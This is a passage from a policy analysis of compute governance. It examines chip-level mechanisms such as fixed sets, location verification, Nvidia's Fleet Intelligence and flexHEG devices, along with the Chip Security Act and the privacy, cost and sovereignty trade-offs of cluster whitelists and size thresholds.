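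A stronger version requires a new chip design. Petrie would spread perhaps 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each controlling something the chip needs to work. At 40,000 transistors per block, they would take up 400 million transistors, or half a percent of the transistors in an H100. Ansari thinks this transistor budget looks tight once designers add protection against tampering.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, plans to introduce a bill in early 2027 that would require chips to have an active licence to run, according to *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*, a report by the Israeli news site ynet.

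### Fixed sets

Kulp and colleagues also proposed limiting cluster size directly with what they call a fixed set. Each chip would hold a signed list of the chips it may exchange data with at high speed. When somebody connects two chips, each would prove its identity by signing a random number from the other, and they would open a fast link only if both are on the list. Any other connection would stay slow. Aguirre's plan includes a similar allow-list.

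If a chip's list names only fifteen partners, its owner can't use it in a tightly connected cluster of more than sixteen. The authority doesn't have to know where the chip is or who owns it. This makes the fixed set the best match for a density threshold, and a whitelisted data center would get a longer list. The authority would have to make sure sets never overlapped, because a chip in two sets could pass data between them. It would also have to sign new lists whenever an operator replaced broken chips, which would be routine in a cluster of 100,000.

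The difficult decision is how slow to make the connections outside the set. Ansari describes a proposal, which began with a BIS request for comments, to keep them below one gigabyte per second. By comparison, an H100 can exchange data with its neighbours at up to 900 gigabytes per second. But the limit may still allow fast connections between groups of chips. If it applies to each chip, sixteen chips can together send up to 16 gigabytes (128 gigabits) per second, which is above the speed at which links counted as cluster connections under President Biden's 2023 order.

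Consider again a model with 100 billion parameters, for which each group of chips has to send out 200 gigabytes of corrections.

| Limit outside the set | Time to send the corrections | Average per step if sent every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte per second for each of 16 chips | 12.5 seconds | 0.025 seconds |
| 1 gigabyte per second for the whole set | 200 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| 10 megabits per second for the whole set | 44 hours | 5 minutes |

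A limit of one gigabyte per second would hardly slow a developer who used training methods suited to slow links. The authority could set a far lower limit, because answering a thousand users takes only about 2 megabits per second, but this would hinder other ordinary work. At 10 megabits per second, loading a new 100-gigabyte model would take about 22 hours, and scientists who connect many chips to simulate the weather couldn't work at all without a longer list. Ansari found no published analysis of which limit would prevent frontier training while allowing legitimate computing on this scale.

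Al Ramiah and colleagues doubt that networking limits will remain useful for long. They cite research in which large-scale training needed only about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips. This objection is serious for a generous limit but weaker for a very strict one, because sending even a hundredth of the corrections over a 10-megabit link would take 26 minutes.

No chip has such a limit built in. Inspectors could impose a similar limit at known sites by restricting the cables and switches, and Ansari expects that to be possible fairly soon. This method would not affect a hidden cluster.

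### Location verification

A chip can also help to prove where it is. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. The server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so the time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 metres in a microsecond. If the chip's reply arrives 10 microseconds after the server sends its signal, the round trip is at most 3,000 metres, so the chip is within about 1.5 kilometres of the server. Light is about a third slower in optical fibre, so a chip connected by fibre would be within one kilometre.

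Extra delay can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so a distant chip can't pass as a nearby one as long as its key stays inside it. Ansari therefore rates this method harder to fool than satellite positioning.

Real measurements are much less precise than the example. The 10 microseconds have to cover the time the chip takes to sign the reply and the network takes to route it. Each extra millisecond adds 150 kilometres to the possible distance. The server may also be far away. Brass and Aarne, whose analysis Ansari cites, estimate that several dozen servers could cover the world for less than $1 million over several years. If the nearest server is 500 kilometres away by fibre, the reply takes at least 5 milliseconds, which proves only that the chip is within 750 kilometres.

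The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A circle with a 20-mile radius covers more than four times the area of Singapore.

That is accurate enough for some uses of a whitelist. The authority could tell that a chip meant for a listed site in Malaysia was still in the region and not in Shenzhen, though it might not be able to tell the southern edge of Malaysia from Singapore. The method is nearly useless for a density threshold, because 1,000 chips within the same 20 miles might be in one cluster or in sixty unconnected offices. Even with accuracy of 1.5 kilometres, the authority would know only that the chips were close together, not whether they were connected.

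According to ynet's summary of a September 2026 CSET study, location checks are the most effective and economical option, but they reveal smuggling only after it has happened and can't disconnect the chip. Combining them with licensing would help, because the authority could renew a chip's licence only after the chip passed a location check. A chip that had been moved or had stopped responding would then soon stop working.

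### What Nvidia has shipped

Nvidia already offers a form of location checking in Fleet Intelligence, a free program that operators install on their servers. Nvidia describes it as read-only, meaning it collects data but can't change how the server works. The chip signs measurements of its own configuration, and an Nvidia service compares them with the expected values. Nvidia estimates which country a chip is in from this signed data and from delays in the chip's communication with Nvidia's servers, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*, which relays a Reuters report. Wccftech reports that Nvidia has confirmed the tool contains no kill switch.

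The program was optional when Nvidia launched it in December 2025. In early November 2026, Nvidia began requiring it for cloud providers in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the program for all "neoclouds" (newer, AI-focused cloud companies) outside the United States. The neoclouds will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits.

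Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company also has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or penalise anyone who ignores it.

Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips. Even if they were all B200s, they would make up about 1% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's count. The program can monitor H100s and H200s, but the signed checks work only on Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. If someone removes a chip from an enrolled server, Nvidia can see that the chip has stopped reporting but not where it went.

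The program also records how busy the chips are and monitors the links between them. For a density threshold, this data could be more useful than location because it might show how many chips are working together. Nvidia has promised only identity and location for the audits, so a regulator would need a separate agreement or a law to get the rest.

Operators that want more chips have a good reason to cooperate. The head of sales at International Computer Concepts, an American server seller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin (2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*) that the company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval. An owner that already has all the chips it needs has much less reason to install it.

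### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make some form of tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require advanced AI chips sent abroad to have a mechanism that can show whether anyone has diverted them. Lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported.

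The bill had not become law by early December 2026. In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Eastland quotes unnamed sources as saying that the last senator whose approval the bill needed had just agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the act in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, who cosponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from *MIT Technology Review* and notes that the representatives put nothing in writing. His account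 is one politician's memory of a conversation, but Nvidia's decision two weeks later to require Fleet Intelligence makes it easier to believe, at least for tracking by country.

The act may require less than its name suggests. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's text, under which the Commerce Department could choose software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random, so an operator might have time to move things before the auditors arrive. The same text gives the department up to a year after enactment, or until late 2027 if the bill becomes law this month. Eastland's sources say the bill has changed little since that text.

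The act has other limits as a way to enforce a whitelist or a threshold. It calls for techniques that are feasible on the date of enactment, which seems to exclude anything that needs new chip hardware. It also covers chips only when they are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so a chip in Texas would be outside the law, and one already running in Johor would apparently stay outside until its owner moved or sold it. The provisions that Rehman quotes don't limit how many chips an owner may connect.

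### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Each of the mechanisms so far does one job. In *Part II* of a study for the British research agency ARIA, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose a device that could do all of these jobs, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It consists of a "guarantee processor" that monitors the AI chip and a secure enclosure that protects both the processor and the chip from tampering.

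In the strongest design, the guarantee processor sits on the path that data take into and out of the AI chip, for example in the part that connects it to the network. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The processor reads and encrypts the data that pass between the chip and the outside.
2. It compares the work with a set of rules, such as a limit on the operations in one training run. Processors on different chips share their counts, so that a run across many chips has one total.
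3. If the work breaks a rule, the processor can record the fact or stop the data.
4. To change the rules, a required number of named parties, which could be governments, must sign an update.
5. If anyone opens the enclosure, it keeps evidence of the damage or permanently disables the chip.

For the whitelist, this device could hold a licence and confirm what a listed operator has declared. For the density threshold, it could hold a fixed set. If governments agreed, they could use the updates to keep up with better algorithms, for example by lowering a limit of 1,000 H100s to 300 after a year without replacing any chips.

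How strong the enclosure must be depends on what the owner has promised. If inspectors only want to verify past work, an enclosure that shows evidence of tampering is enough. If the owner has promised never to exceed a limit, the device must be able to disable the chip before the owner can exceed it, because an owner who openly abandons the agreement won't care about leaving evidence. The power to disable chips remotely raises strong political objections.

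Almost none of this exists as a product. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use from outside. They wanted the full system ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, because companies plan to build so many data centers between 2025 and 2030.

### How long would it take?

Petrie and Aarne estimate that building the device into new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to have its full effect, counting from when manufacturers begin serious work. Adding it to all the leading designs might take one to four years, and the older chips might remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after that. If manufacturers began in January 2027, the process would end between late 2030 and late 2034, well after the target of 2027.

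*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a similar estimate by Aarne and others for on-chip mechanisms in general. They expect development to take 18 months to four years and the new chips to take another four years to spread, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. Ansari's timetable isn't much more pessimistic than the advocates' own. His review differs mainly in separating mechanisms that exist from those that people have only described.

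| Mechanism | Tool it serves | Does it need new silicon? | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | Whitelist | Yes, to resist a determined owner | Needs research and development |
| Fixed set | Density threshold | Yes, unless inspectors restrict cables and switches | Speculative on the chip, near-term outside it |
| Location verification | Whitelist | No, for a rough location | Near-term in software, needs research in hardware |
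| FlexHEG | Both | Yes, for the strongest version | Needs research and development |

"Near-term" mechanisms are those that engineers could build without fundamental research. Mechanisms that need research are plausible but have no working prototype, and speculative mechanisms have no clear path to building one.

Ansari doesn't call any of these mechanisms impossible, but everything he rates as ready today works without changing the chips, such as cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspection and export controls. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative". Petrie and colleagues, by contrast, are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible, though they accept that early versions may be less secure and that strong physical protection could take several years.

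Ansari reviewed published work and did not test any hardware. When his sources disagreed about how ready a technology was, he took the more cautious view. His rating for location software has held up so far, since Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available in May 2026, a month after the review.

He also argues that these mechanisms don't have to be perfect. Cheating should cost companies and private groups more than compliance does, and if a government tampers with its own chips, inspectors should be able to find the evidence. Even a government would struggle to alter thousands of chips one at a time. This difficulty helps protect a threshold of 100,000 chips, but it does much less for a threshold of sixteen, which a government could break by altering only seventeen chips. A low threshold therefore needs better protection on each chip.

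### Chips already sold

Enforcement built into new chips would not affect the 20 million H100-equivalents that people already own. In their estimate, Petrie and Aarne treat old chips as irrelevant once they are no longer useful for frontier development. This makes sense for a threshold that covers only the largest clusters, but an H100 will still perform 10^15 operations per second in 2032, and sixteen of them will still count under MIRI's limit.

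The number of unprotected chips will keep growing until protected ones go on sale. If the world's stock of AI compute doubles every nine months, as recent sales suggest, it will reach about 50 million H100-equivalents in one year and 800 million in four. That growth may well slow, because the chips would need so much electricity. Even so, a three-year delay in designing the new chips would probably leave far more compute outside the scheme than exists now.

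There are two ways to add controls to an existing chip. The first is a firmware update. Petrie and Aarne think it may be possible to write firmware for current chips that requires occasional permission from the manufacturer or a regulator. Many chips accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, and some also block a return to older versions, so an owner couldn't easily undo the update. A regulator could require whitelisted data centers to install it, but the owner of a hidden cluster would leave the old firmware in place. Firmware also protects less well than purpose-built hardware against an owner with physical access to the chip.

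The second way is to attach a separate device. Petrie and Aarne suggest plugging a guarantee processor into a spare slot in the server or replacing the network card with a secure version. This avoids waiting for a new chip design, but an owner could disconnect the device more easily than something built into the chip, so it would need a good enclosure. Workers would also have to visit every server, so the regulator would again need to know where each one is.

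### Chips from other makers

The United States can require American companies, and factories that depend on American technology, to build a licence or a fixed set into their chips, but a Chinese company such as Huawei could go on making chips without either. A fixed set in Nvidia's chips would keep them from forming fast links with Huawei's, but it couldn't stop a thousand Huawei chips from connecting to each other.

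Epoch AI estimates that only about a tenth of recent AI compute has gone to China, so Chinese-made chips are still a small part of the total. Assessments differ on how long this will last. Ansari cites one that Chinese manufacturing is generations behind in important areas, and another that Chinese chips are approaching the performance of recent Western designs. He concludes that governments have a limited period in which a few manufacturers could put the same controls in nearly all new chips. The controls might take eight years to develop and spread, so that period could end before they are in place.

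A treaty between the United States and China could require Huawei to use the same mechanisms as Nvidia. Each country would then worry that the other had hidden a back door in them. Petrie and Aarne therefore want the guarantee processor to be open-source, so that outsiders can check it. They also want it to work with chips from several makers, and they consider the attachable version especially useful in countries that can't buy Nvidia's newest products.

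If China stayed outside the scheme, other governments could still refuse to whitelist any data center that used chips without the controls. That would keep such chips out of approved sites in their own territory, but it would not affect a cluster in China.

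## What would the two tools cost, and who would pay?

Registration and inspection would cost the largest AI companies very little compared with what they spend on chips. Others would bear a heavier burden. Users might lose privacy, small owners might face fixed expenses they could barely afford, and countries with few data centers might depend on a foreign government's approval.

The inspectors themselves would be cheap. The biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). A permanent post at each of 500 sites would require 2,500 people in total. At $200,000 each, they would cost $500 million a year, less than 0.1% of that spending.

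### Surveillance and state power

Critics of Plan A called its chip controls a "global panopticon", after a prison design in which guards can watch every inmate. The most serious version of this charge concerns what people say to AI systems. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, points out that devices tapping the optical cables would let governments read nearly all AI traffic. If people come to use AI for business, engineering and politics, this access would let a government read almost everything.

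Plan A does include a safeguard called zero data retention, under which the AI company doesn't store users' questions or the answers. But as the same critic describes it, only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide could run consumer services with the full guarantee. Another 100 million could run with a probabilistic guarantee, and 100 billion with no guarantee. If all those limits were reached, the full guarantee would cover about a millionth of all compute. Today's stock of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents would fit within the second limit, so the immediate loss of privacy might be smaller. The full guarantee would still cover only 0.5% of that stock. The critic also sees nothing in the plan that would force either government to keep its promise.

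One of the plan's authors replied that the plan would still work with much more zero data retention, and that the alternatives would probably be worse for privacy. The first point suggests that mass monitoring isn't essential to the plan, but it doesn't explain why governments would keep a safeguard they could remove without breaking the rest of the deal. They would be negotiating with each other, and neither would lose anything by reading its own citizens' messages.

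Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, defends the chip rules by comparing them to the rules on addictive medicines. Those rules haven't made the medicines expensive; a month's supply of the anxiety drug Xanax costs $14. He guesses that Plan A would raise chip prices by a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing power falls by 30% a year. A 5% rise would offset about seven weeks of that fall.

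Alexander's estimate of the overall burden is much less certain. He suggests that if American industries were ranked by how annoying their regulations are, the chip industry would move from about the 50th percentile to about the 95th. He first guessed that it would move from the 40th to the 75th, while a chip expert he consulted said from the 20th to the 95th.

The comparison with medicines works well for the factories and large companies that would do most of the paperwork, because there are fewer chip factories than drug factories and bigger companies own them. Alexander also admits that the medicine rules cause missed prescriptions and occasional crippling shortages. A slow chip regulator could delay legitimate projects in the same way.

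The comparison with medicine works less well for users. A pharmacy's records show which medicine a patient took, but a log of AI conversations could contain a user's medical history, business plans and political opinions. Plan A would also eventually let the United States or China halt the chips in a listed data center, whereas a foreign government can't disable a medicine after a patient has bought it.

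The comparison also depends on the threshold. Alexander separates the direct effect of a rule from the effects of policing it. Banning cocaine led to police raids and street searches, while regulating Xanax factories affected few people outside them. A threshold of 100,000 H100s would be like the factory rules, because inspectors would visit industrial sites. A threshold of sixteen H100s would be closer to drug policing, because governments would have to look for two servers in an office, and Scher and colleagues propose undercover operations against illegal chip dealers.

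Alexander also argues that people already accept similar rules, since hardly anyone objected to the conditions the US government put on some chip sales in January 2026. But those conditions apply to sales to China, so the lack of objection doesn't show that Americans would accept the same checks on their own companies.

Owners of ordinary computers would be less affected for now. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers linked together, which nobody could arrange in secret. But if consumer hardware production were on course to double, the plan suggests tradable production quotas or new chip designs that can't train AI. Alexander expects production to double by the mid-2030s at current growth rates, or sooner if AI causes an economic boom, so the exemption for home computers might last only about a decade.

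Under a whitelist, an operator can report its chips, tenants and bills without revealing what anyone asks a chatbot, and owners below the threshold needn't report anything. The privacy objection is therefore much stronger against checking what the chips compute than against registering them. But a regulator that only registers chips can't tell a banned training run from a permitted one, so protecting privacy makes it harder to be sure that nobody is cheating.

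A law could list what inspectors may never collect, but agencies sometimes stretch their powers. According to WilmerHale, BIS appears to have done so in the November 2026 rule.

### Small owners and large cloud companies

Any licence requirement gives an advantage to companies that can easily meet it. CSIS counted 19 requirements for universal VEU status under the AI Diffusion Rule, including staff vetting, security during transport and procedures for disposing of old chips. A new competitor would have had to build systems for much of this that the large cloud companies already had.

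The table shows why the same duties can't apply to everyone. It uses an illustrative cost of $1 million a year for meeting a full set of requirements, whatever the size of the cluster.

| H100s | Cost of the chips | Yearly compliance cost as a share of the chip cost |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | $640,000 | 156% |
| 100 | $4 million | 25% |
| 750 | $30 million | 3.3% |
| 20,000 | $800 million | 0.13% |
| 100,000 | $4 billion | 0.03% |

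Security costs would rise somewhat with size, so the real differences would be smaller. But a university with sixteen H100s might still spend more on compliance every year than it spent on the chips. A threshold low enough to cover that university would be affordable only if small owners had much lighter duties, such as registering serial numbers and accepting an occasional visit.

It is hard to say how many universities and small firms each threshold would affect. Epoch AI's ownership data put about 3.36 million H100-equivalents in a mixed group of smaller owners, but don't break that group down by size. If all of this compute were in clusters just above the threshold, there would be at most 210,000 clusters of 16, 33,600 of 100, or 4,480 of 750. The true numbers must be far lower, because the group includes some large AI cloud companies.

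Waiting for approval could cost more than the paperwork. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt data center in the United States that would be worth roughly $10 billion over its life, and found that opening it late would reduce that value.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |

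Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that the model depends on many contestable assumptions, and they trust its trends more than its exact figures. They mostly studied slow permits and grid connections, but a late licence would keep a data center closed too. A regulator could avoid most of the loss by reviewing the application during construction, since an American project typically takes about 24 months from approval to running its first chips.

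Delays are likely to be worse for small companies than the model implies, because it assumes the owner pays for the project with its own cash, while most newcomers have to borrow. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, expects the November rule to delay new projects with Chinese links by months, and says lenders will wait if a borrower can't tell them when the chips will arrive. Katten says the rule may also affect the companies that finance data centers, which gives a cautious bank another reason to prefer an established borrower.

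CSIS describes how requiring approval to buy chips could help the large cloud companies. Suppose a Malaysian developer has finished a building and owes loan payments, but is still waiting for approval. The developer will probably lease the building to an American company that already has approval and can fill it immediately. The American company's customers will then build their software around its services, which makes it expensive to leave.

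The November rule's exemption for American-owned companies creates a similar advantage in Southeast Asia. CNA lists telephone companies, research institutes and national AI projects among the buyers that still need a licence. This is fairly good evidence that controls can favour big incumbents, but a whitelist meant for oversight would not need such an exemption.

Defenders can also point out that the market was concentrated before anyone proposed a whitelist. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. A small firm could avoid the compliance costs by renting from a listed operator, and Hendrichs expects companies that rent from American clouds to suffer less under the November rule. But the firm may then be renting from a competitor. The law could require listed operators to offer all qualified tenants the same terms.

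Plan A tries to spread power by making companies publish the research behind their models. It predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute. Alexander is less optimistic, because a government could adopt the parts that concentrate power and leave out the rest. A government could easily pass a whitelist and a threshold into law without requiring companies to share research.

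### Depending on another country's list

Most countries have no large AI data centers. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, cites Oxford research that found such data centers in only 32 countries and none in more than 150. American and Chinese companies ran over 90% of the data centers that other organisations used for AI work.

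If those two governments kept the list, they would decide who could run the computers that much of the world's AI depends on. Even rich countries would be affected. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the European Union's share of high-performance AI compute below 5%, compared with about 75% for the United States.

The reaction to the November rule shows that such decisions can quickly hurt countries that took no part in them. IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation* reports that shares in two Malaysian companies exposed to the data center boom, MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, each fell nearly 20% on 17 November. Shares in YTL Power, which works with Nvidia, fell almost 10%. Malaysia had recorded 385.7 billion ringgit of data center investment since 2021.

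A single day's share prices reflect investors' fear more than economic damage. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* expects slower investment into 2027, especially in Malaysia and Thailand, but also expects that demand from local businesses and governments should sustain the wider industry. One analyst told CNA that Singapore might even become more attractive to investors if it showed it had the problem under control. That benefit depends on Washington recognising Singapore's effort.

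A fixed limit on a whole country's compute can also become tighter over time. CSIS calculated that under the AI Diffusion Rule, a middle-tier country's quota of about 50,000 H100s would have allowed about 13,200 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. The quota's total computing power stayed the same, but the leading companies were buying far more of the new chips each year. A country under such a limit can therefore train better models as algorithms improve and still fall further behind the frontier.

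Remote shutdown is a more frightening form of dependence. If a hospital uses AI chips to read its scans, and the chips have to download a new licence every month, a network failure could stop the chips from working. An air-gapped government system, which is deliberately cut off from the internet, couldn't use such chips at all.

Offline licensing solves this part of the problem because the licence can arrive on a USB stick. But the hospital still needs somebody to sign the licence, and a foreign authority might refuse.

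Longer licences would give the hospital more time to find a replacement, but would also let a cheat train a model for longer. A year-long licence for 100 H100s running at half speed would permit about 1.6 × 10^24 operations, more than MIRI's limit for a whole training run. A safer compromise would be to keep licences short and give a trusted local body a few emergency ones. A hospital with only a handful of chips could be exempt.

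Two governments that can halt each other's chips might do so for the wrong reasons. The critic of Plan A compares this with nuclear deterrence, where radar can show fairly clearly whether missiles are on their way. AI has no equivalent, because experts may disagree about whether a project is dangerous at all. A country whose economy relied less on AI chips might even gain from a shutdown that hit both sides. The plan's author replied that an arrangement with few formal rules would still be better than the present situation. That may be true for the United States and China, but a hospital in a third country could lose its computers over a dispute it had no part in.

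*Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) recommends that the United States offer its partners plenty of computing power below the frontier, along with technology that protects their privacy. The technology could reassure a government that worries about foreigners reading its data, but it wouldn't help with the worry that Washington might one day refuse to renew a licence.

### Would buyers turn to Huawei?

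A country that dislikes the American list may buy its chips elsewhere. Egan warns that relying too heavily on restrictions could alienate allies and encourage rival supply chains. CSIS adds that middle-tier countries might develop their own mid-range AI technology rather than side with China, accepting weaker performance in return for more independence.

Malaysia is the best current example. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Malaysian government was leaning towards Huawei's Ascend 910C for a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit, or about $494 million. No foreign government had openly chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones before. The US government had warned in 2025 that using this chip anywhere in the world could break its export rules, but the warning had evidently not led Malaysia to rule it out.

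But Malaysia had signed nothing, and the report relied on unnamed sources. The project is also small, at about 0.5% of the country's recorded data center investment since 2021. It shows that a government is willing to consider Huawei, but not that Huawei can replace Nvidia.

In February 2025, CSIS put Huawei's chips one to two generations behind Nvidia's. Stan reports that they still trailed by a wide margin in September 2026, and that the newer Ascend 950 line remained in limited production.

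China also makes too few chips to supply many foreign customers. CFR estimates that a million H200s would raise China's capacity in 2026 by 250%, which implies that Chinese chips alone would provide very roughly 400,000 H200-equivalents. Google shipped about five times that much computing power in its own chips in a single quarter, according to Epoch AI's figures. Chinese companies will probably want most of the domestic supply.

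For now, a shortage of good Chinese chips limits how many buyers can switch to them. This could change over the decade or so that a serious agreement might have to last. According to Egan, China is investing close to $100 billion in its chip industry through a single state fund. A strict list would also give Chinese chipmakers more potential customers abroad.

A low threshold would become hard to enforce sooner than a high one. A company would need an enormous supply of Huawei chips to build an unlisted cluster equal to 100,000 H100s, but it could exceed a limit of sixteen with a few servers. China already makes far more chips than that would take.

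Switching suppliers would be much less useful if China helped to run the list, because inspectors would then track Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's. The critic of Plan A doubts that China would agree. He puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and notes that China leads in areas such as batteries, industrial robots and electricity generation, so it may not think it needs rescuing. The plan's author replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. Each side may want an agreement most when it is behind, so they may not both want one at the same time.

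### High and low thresholds

The choice of threshold largely determines who pays.

| | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs approval | Also small firms, universities and some hospitals | Also mid-sized cloud companies and large research centers | Mainly the biggest AI and cloud companies |
| Heaviest cost to owners | Fixed compliance costs | Waiting, and checks on tenants | Delay or refusal of a very large project |
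| Effect on privacy | Little large-scale computing escapes inspection | Many organisations can compute privately | Nearly everyone outside the biggest companies can compute privately |
| Countries affected | Almost all | Most with an AI industry | The few with very large sites |
| Chinese chips needed to evade it | A few servers | A small data center | A large share of a year's output |

With a lower threshold, the big companies would still need approval, and so would thousands of smaller owners. The smaller owners would bear the highest costs relative to their size, although most of them don't intend to train a dangerous model. But including them would make it harder to evade the rules by assembling a secret cluster from many small ones.

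With a high threshold, the companies that pay can afford the cost and pass it on to their customers. The main danger is to a growing competitor. Under a limit of 100,000 H100s, a company with 99,000 would have no duties, but buying another 1,000 would leave it needing the regulator's approval just as it began to challenge the leaders. Duties that increased gradually with size would make that step less abrupt, but the regulator could still refuse approval.
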